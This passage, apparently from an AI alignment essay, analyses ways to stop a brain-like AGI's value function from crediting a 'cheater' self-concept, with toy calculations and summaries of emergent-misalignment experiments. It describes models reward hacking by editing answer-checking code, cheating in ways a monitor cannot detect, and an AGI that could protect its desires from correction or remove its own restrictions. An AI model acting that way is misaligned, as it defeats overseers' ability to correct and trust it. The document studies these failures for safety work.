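The simplest design leaves the self-concept S out of the value function's inputs, so reward cannot be credited to it. The world-model still contains S, so the AGI can know that it cheats. Programmers would have to identify every concept in the world-model that describes the AGI's character and disconnect it from the value function. In the earlier table of architectures, this design reduced to zero the value of a misdeed that has only the self-concept in common with the rewarded cheating.

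That result assumed that nothing else in the thought could stand in for S. Suppose that whenever the AGI thinks of itself as a cheat, it also imagines an onlooker's verdict on how clever it is. Call this verdict P, and suppose it is active at 0.4 whenever S is active at 0.5. The rewarded thought is now φ = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). If the weights start at zero and the AGI repeats the cheat until this thought is worth 1, each concept's weight ends up as its activity divided by the sum of the squared activities:

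1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 1.66

Misleading someone in conversation activates S and P at 0.5 and 0.4, so its value is (0.25 + 0.16)/1.66 = 0.247. If the programmers hide S, the denominator falls to 1.41, but misleading someone still has a value of 0.16/1.41 = 0.113 because some of the credit has gone to P.

| What the value function receives | Final weights on T, R, S, P | Misdeed sharing S and P |
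|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.602, 0.301, 0.301, 0.241 | 0.247 |
| Everything except S | 0.709, 0.355, 0, 0.284 | 0.113 |
| Everything except S and P | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0 |

Hiding S removes only slightly more than half of the misdeed's value. A real self-concept would probably have many accompanying features like P. With three of them, each active at 0.4, hiding S would lower the misdeed's value by only about a quarter, from 0.369 to 0.277. The programmers could hide these features too, but a useful AGI presumably has to care what people think of its work, so they might not want to hide every imagined verdict.

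The leak depends on P being present every time the AGI cheats. If the AGI often cheats without imagining an onlooker and gets the same reward, P loses its value, just as S does when the AGI's thoughts vary.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested something close to this design. Nadaf had a language model read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so any difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. In four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activity throughout training.

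Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Both scores depended on the same alignment ratings, which partly explains the drop in the task score. Nadaf couldn't tell whether the method had removed a misaligned character or the ability to represent any bad character.

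Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also removes directions during training. It finds them by comparing the original model with one that has already become misaligned. According to Nadaf, it reduced misalignment about tenfold.

Nadaf's method hid the directions from all later processing in the model, including whatever it used to work out what a reckless adviser would say. A brain-like AGI might lose less if programmers hid S only from its value function, because it could still understand cheats, predict them and recognize itself as one.

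Designers would have to hide self-model features from the value function early. When Nadaf removed the relevant directions from an already misaligned model, only 36 percent of the misalignment disappeared.

### Reading without learning

If the value function doesn't take S as an input, S can't restrain the AGI either. In an earlier example, the AGI's weights on the trick, the unearned pass and S were 0.4, 0 and −0.5, and it dropped the trick when S was fully active. Without S as an input, the trick would be worth 0.4 however clearly the AGI saw itself as a cheat.

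Programmers could instead leave S connected but block updates to its weight. Suppose they fix it at −0.5 and the AGI then cheats, with S half active, until the trick is worth 1. The weights end up at (1.08, 0.34, −0.5), compared with (0.967, 0.283, −0.217) if S could change. The fixed negative weight keeps the cheating from spreading, because misleading someone is worth −0.25 instead of −0.108, and finding a lenient reviewer is worth −0.08 instead of 0.033.

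This design doesn't stop the original cheat. Each reward produces a positive error until the trick's value outweighs the dislike, so the AGI ends up liking the trick itself more than it otherwise would. The design also works only if the AGI already dislikes cheats when the programmers fix the weight. P can still gain credit, which would raise the value of misleading someone from −0.25 to −0.15.

In a neural network, the self-concept may be a pattern spread over many inputs instead of a single one. Programmers could then project its direction out of each update:

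Δw = αδ(φ − (u·φ)u)

Here u is a unit vector along the self-concept. If the self-concept is a single input, this is the same as fixing its weight. If u combines S and P in their usual 5:4 ratio, a reward for the usual cheat adds nothing to either.

But suppose the AGI cheats while imagining a more vivid onlooker, with P at 0.8. The formula then subtracts too much from S and too little from P. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, P gains 0.024 and S loses 0.020, so the AGI becomes slightly fonder of impressing people.

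Nadaf also tried removing the persona directions from the weight updates instead of from the model's activity. This had almost no effect: misalignment was 26.6 percent with the filter and 26.7 percent without it. Nadaf attributes this to the updates that cause misalignment lying mostly in other directions. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't perfect. If programmers built the value function as a deep network, filtering its updates might fail for the same reason. A simple sum over concepts has only one weight for S, so holding that weight constant would work, apart from leaks through companions like P.

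### Penalizing a trait or supplying it

Programmers could also let the value function learn normally but penalize it for relying more on the self-concept. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a similar penalty on a language model. They identified 20 internal features that they could push in one direction to make the model misaligned and in the other to repair it. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, such as bad financial advice, and penalized it whenever these features were further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

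At one setting, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93 percent on average across six kinds of training data. The models became only about 4 percent worse at the narrow task, so a model can keep a narrow bad habit without most of the broad misalignment.

With longer training, however, the misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model again and found other features in the same layer that could produce it. These features are much like P, since they took over a role that the penalty had kept the original 20 from filling. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Nadaf describes a similar result from Runjin Chen and colleagues, who penalized a trait's direction and found that the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

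A blunter method penalizes any change in the model's outputs. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that this makes it much harder for a model to learn harmless tasks that differ from what it already does.

Chen and colleagues also proposed the opposite approach, called preventative steering, in which developers supply the unwanted trait during training. The developers first calculate a persona vector, which is the difference between the model's average activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if they add this vector during fine-tuning, the model no longer has to move in that direction to fit the data. They remove the vector afterwards.

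In the three-concept example, this is like adding 1 to S's weight during training. S then contributes 0.5 to the value of the cheat, so the AGI learns only the remaining 0.5. When the programmers remove the added weight, the trick is worth 0.5 and the misdeed that shares only S is worth 0.083. Both values are half what they would otherwise have been. The method weakens the trick as much as the self-concept, but it doesn't interfere with learning from honest work, because S is inactive then.

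*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that preventative steering reduced cheating in a coding game but didn't eliminate it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better balance of safety and task performance from their penalty. The direction of steering also matters. Drake and Eberstadt, cited by Nadaf, found that steering a model away from the misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They think training compensated for the steering.

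Preventative steering is a poor fit for a brain-like AGI. While the steering was on, the AGI would actually like being a cheat, and it would be choosing its own actions. It would also keep learning throughout its working life, so there would be no obvious end of training at which to turn the steering off.

### Switching learning off

Programmers could also set the value function's learning rate to zero whenever the AGI is describing itself. If S is half active every other time the AGI cheats, the value function learns only from the times when S is inactive, and the weights settle at (0.8, 0.4, 0). P gains no weight either, because it is active only when S is. This handles companions such as P better than hiding S does, even if the programmers have never identified them.

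Switching off learning whenever the AGI thinks about itself would also block correction. Suppose a programmer reprimands the AGI for being dishonest. If the reprimand makes the AGI think about its own character, learning stops and its desires don't change. If the AGI understood the switch, it could protect any desire by thinking about itself at the right moments.

The switch also needs a threshold. If learning stops only when S's activation is above 0.2, an AGI that always cheats with S at 0.1 can still end up with a weight of 0.079 on S. An AGI that describes copying as "reading the requirements closely" wouldn't trigger the switch at all.

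Ward and colleagues tested a similar filter on a small language model in six simple tasks. They excluded from training every example flagged by a monitor that could recognize only some forms of cheating. The model still learned to cheat, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. A filter on self-description could likewise leave an AGI that still cheats but doesn't describe its actions as cheating.

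The crudest switch stops all learning at a fixed time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give some support for this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Only 2 of the 12 open models they fine-tuned consistently became misaligned, and the misalignment appeared after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task. When they repeated the experiment with medical data, stopping early avoided the spread to untruthfulness in 67 percent of cases.

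This doesn't directly contradict Byrnes's objection that an AGI may learn the wrong lesson first. Schreiber and Goldstein wanted to keep the narrow lesson and avoid a broader one, whereas Byrnes thinks the narrow lesson could already be wrong. In the cheat example, the AGI also starts learning the broader lesson right away, because the misdeed has a sixth of the trick's value from the first reward onwards.

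Misalignment might also begin before it shows in a model's answers. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than a first step on the same code with an educational framing did. After 375 steps, the models' actual answers still didn't show that difference.

### A separate value function for the self

Programmers could give the self-concept a different source of credit instead of blocking credit to it. One value function would take T and R as inputs and learn from the grading script. A second, slower one would take S and P and learn from its own reward. Each would have its own prediction error, and the AGI would judge a plan by the sum of the two functions' outputs.

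Suppose the second reward is −0.6 whenever the AGI believes it is cheating, like the shame in the earlier example. The first value function settles at (0.8, 0.4), while the second assigns S and P a combined value of −0.6. The trick is then worth 0.4, finding a lenient reviewer −0.4 and misleading someone −0.6. The AGI with lasting shame reached the same values earlier, but it had to cheat without thinking about itself half the time for its value function to tell S apart from the trick, whereas this design has the separation built in.

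A slow value function is less vulnerable to a single misleading reward, but it can fall behind a faster one. If the first value function has a learning rate of 0.1 and the second has a rate of 0.01, ten cheats bring the trick's value to 0.74, while the second function has learned only −0.02 of disapproval. The second function would need about 170 cheats to learn half of the −0.6, so the programmers would have to train it before the AGI had a chance to open a test file.

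Choosing the second reward is the harder problem. This reward has to depend on what the AGI believes about its own conduct, not just on what people notice, and nobody yet knows how to write one that does.

The closest experimental method is gradient routing, which sends the learning from selected examples to a chosen part of a network that developers can later delete. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in a five-by-five grid to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. They could check which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts in those episodes and go to nearby ghosts in the others.

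The researchers then gave the agent one module for diamonds and another for ghosts. In episodes they could check, only the matching module learned. Using the diamond module alone, the agent performed reasonably well even when they could check only 1 percent of the squares. At 5 percent, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much checking.

Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to an 8-billion-parameter language model that could cheat at a number game by changing the code that checked its answers. Their monitor detected only one cheat, which was replacing the check with one that always passes. When they penalized that cheat, the model switched to deleting one of the game's rules from the check, and did so in about 26 percent of its attempts.

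With gradient routing, attempts that the monitor flagged updated only a disposable set of parameters, while all other attempts updated both that set and a permanent one. During training, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38 percent of its attempts. After the researchers deleted the disposable parameters, the model hardly used any kind of cheat and solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they used the same two sets of parameters without routing, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of its attempts.

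Cloud and colleagues attribute results like these to absorption, in which the chosen region also takes over related material that nobody labeled. When they sent only the learning for the word "California" to one position in a language model's internal activity, that position also became linked to Oregon, Texas and Florida. If absorption worked in a value function, routing S to a disposable part might bring P along, but it might also bring "I am honest", which the programmers would want to keep. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence that absorption explains their results. The model may instead have tried few new cheats because the detectable one still worked.

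Deleting part of a network can remove useful abilities too. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the region that held a model's knowledge of virology, its prediction error increased more on ordinary text than on virology. A short period of further training reversed most of the increase on ordinary text. Ward and colleagues found that gradient routing often led to worse task performance than a penalty did, possibly because the model had stored some useful skills in the disposable parameters.

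They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on coding examples, with only a fifth of the cheating examples labeled. When a prompt told the model to cheat on 99 test tasks, it never did so after the deletion, whereas the original model cheated on about 30 percent of them. Without that prompt, most of the methods they tried led to little cheating, so the comparison was less clear. They point out that refusing to cheat on request could be a fault, since the model was ignoring its instructions. An AGI with the same limitation might be a poor security tester.

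### Finding the self in a world-model that changes

All these designs require programmers to identify the self-concept among unlabeled concepts. They could adapt Nadaf's method by showing the AGI the same record of work twice, once as its own and once as another system's, and looking for the difference. That would find concepts related to the self in general, so to isolate S they would also have to vary whether the work was honest.

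Byrnes points out that first-person concepts are hard to identify. Programmers can find "human flourishing" by observing which parts of the world-model become active when someone in a video talks about it. To find "I am being helpful", they would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and its behavior doesn't show whether it is sincere. "I am someone who cheats" is somewhat easier to find, because they can leave a test file open and wait for the AGI to copy from it. But the copying still wouldn't show whether the AGI thought of itself as a cheat or as a careful reader.

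The AGI will also keep forming new concepts. It might come to think of itself as a "resourceful operator", and if that concept didn't exist when the programmers made their list, nothing would stop it from gaining credit. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw no sign that the meaning of their 20 features had changed, and concluded that the set had been incomplete from the start. In an AGI that learned for years, the listed features could change meaning and the list could also be incomplete.

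### What the AGI would lose

Excluding too much from the value function would damage planning. In the earlier cake example, suppose that nausea contributes −0.5 to the thought of placing the order, the cake contributes 0.4, and the self-concept of being a person with foresight contributes 0.2. The total is 0.1, so you place the order. If the value function excludes the self-concept, the total is −0.1 and you don't.

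The damage would be worse if the programmers also hid the Active Self, the AGI's concept of itself as the one who acts. Its value function might then be unable to distinguish "I will fix the leap years" from "someone will fix the leap years".

Blocking an AGI from learning to like being a cheat may also stop it from learning to like being honest. One compromise is to make the block one-sided, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did with their penalty. The weight on "I am someone who cheats" could fall but never rise, while the weight on "I am honest" could move either way. Shame and punishment could still teach the AGI something about its character.

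But the programmers would have to decide which self-concepts were good, and the AGI could still apply the good ones to bad conduct. If it copied answers while thinking "I am being thorough", the reward would make it prouder of being thorough and more inclined to copy answers.

These designs don't stop the AGI from liking the cheat itself. With S and P both hidden, the trick is still worth 1, and an AGI that had practiced many tricks would still be keen to try new ones. Byrnes's argument about scheming would still apply, since it doesn't require a self-concept. The designs address only the additional risk that the AGI will misbehave when it has nothing to gain except being the sort of agent that cheats.

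### An AGI that can edit itself

A capable AGI might remove the restriction. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that an AGI could build a successor with different code for updating desires, or a button that lets it inspect each change and undo it. People have little experience with this option because brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

An AGI whose value function had never credited S wouldn't like being a cheat, but it might still remove the restriction for practical reasons. If it noticed that it kept abandoning long projects because it took no satisfaction in being someone who finishes them, it might reconnect its self-concepts to the value function to get more done. The next time it was rewarded for cheating, S could then gain value.

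If the AGI already liked being a cheat, it would have a reason to protect that desire by resisting the restriction. This is another reason to install the restriction before the AGI gets any reward for cheating.

### Setting a value by hand

Byrnes's 2023 "plan for mediocre alignment" also changes the value function directly, but it adds value to a chosen concept instead of preventing a concept from gaining value. Programmers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the world-model and set its value very high. They would then either stop the AGI's desires from changing or, more realistically, limit the changes so that this desire never fades and no other becomes comparably strong.

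Byrnes compares this to hearing the person you most admire say that the moon is wonderful. You might start collecting pictures of it, and you would certainly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. People can value the moon even though it makes little sense to call the moon itself good or bad, and that value affects every plan that involves it.

The plan could work even if S received some credit. Suppose the programmers give human flourishing a weight of 5, and the AGI expects a particular lie to reduce flourishing by 0.1. The lie then loses 0.5, more than the 0.167 it gained from S in the original example. Copying the test answers is harder to prevent because it is worth 1. If the useless date function would do as much harm as the lie, copying would still be worth 0.5. But if the programmers also capped every other weight at 0.2, copying would be worth at most 0.4 before counting the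 harm and −0.1 afterwards. The AGI would then reject copying, whether or not it thought of itself as a cheat, though a lie that harmed nobody could still appeal to it.

The cap might make the AGI less capable, because both people and AGIs rely on learned habits that have gained value of their own. Byrnes thinks the loss could be small if the AGI does most of its work by planning, and that the programmers could allow such habits as long as the habits stayed weak.

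He has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. His main worry is that the concept of human flourishing is a loose bundle of associations that will change as the AGI learns. Eventually the AGI will consider actions that fit some of those associations and conflict with others. A person in that position would keep consulting their innate social reactions until they reached a view, but this AGI would have none to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with better ones that start with no value, and become indifferent to the people it was supposed to care about.
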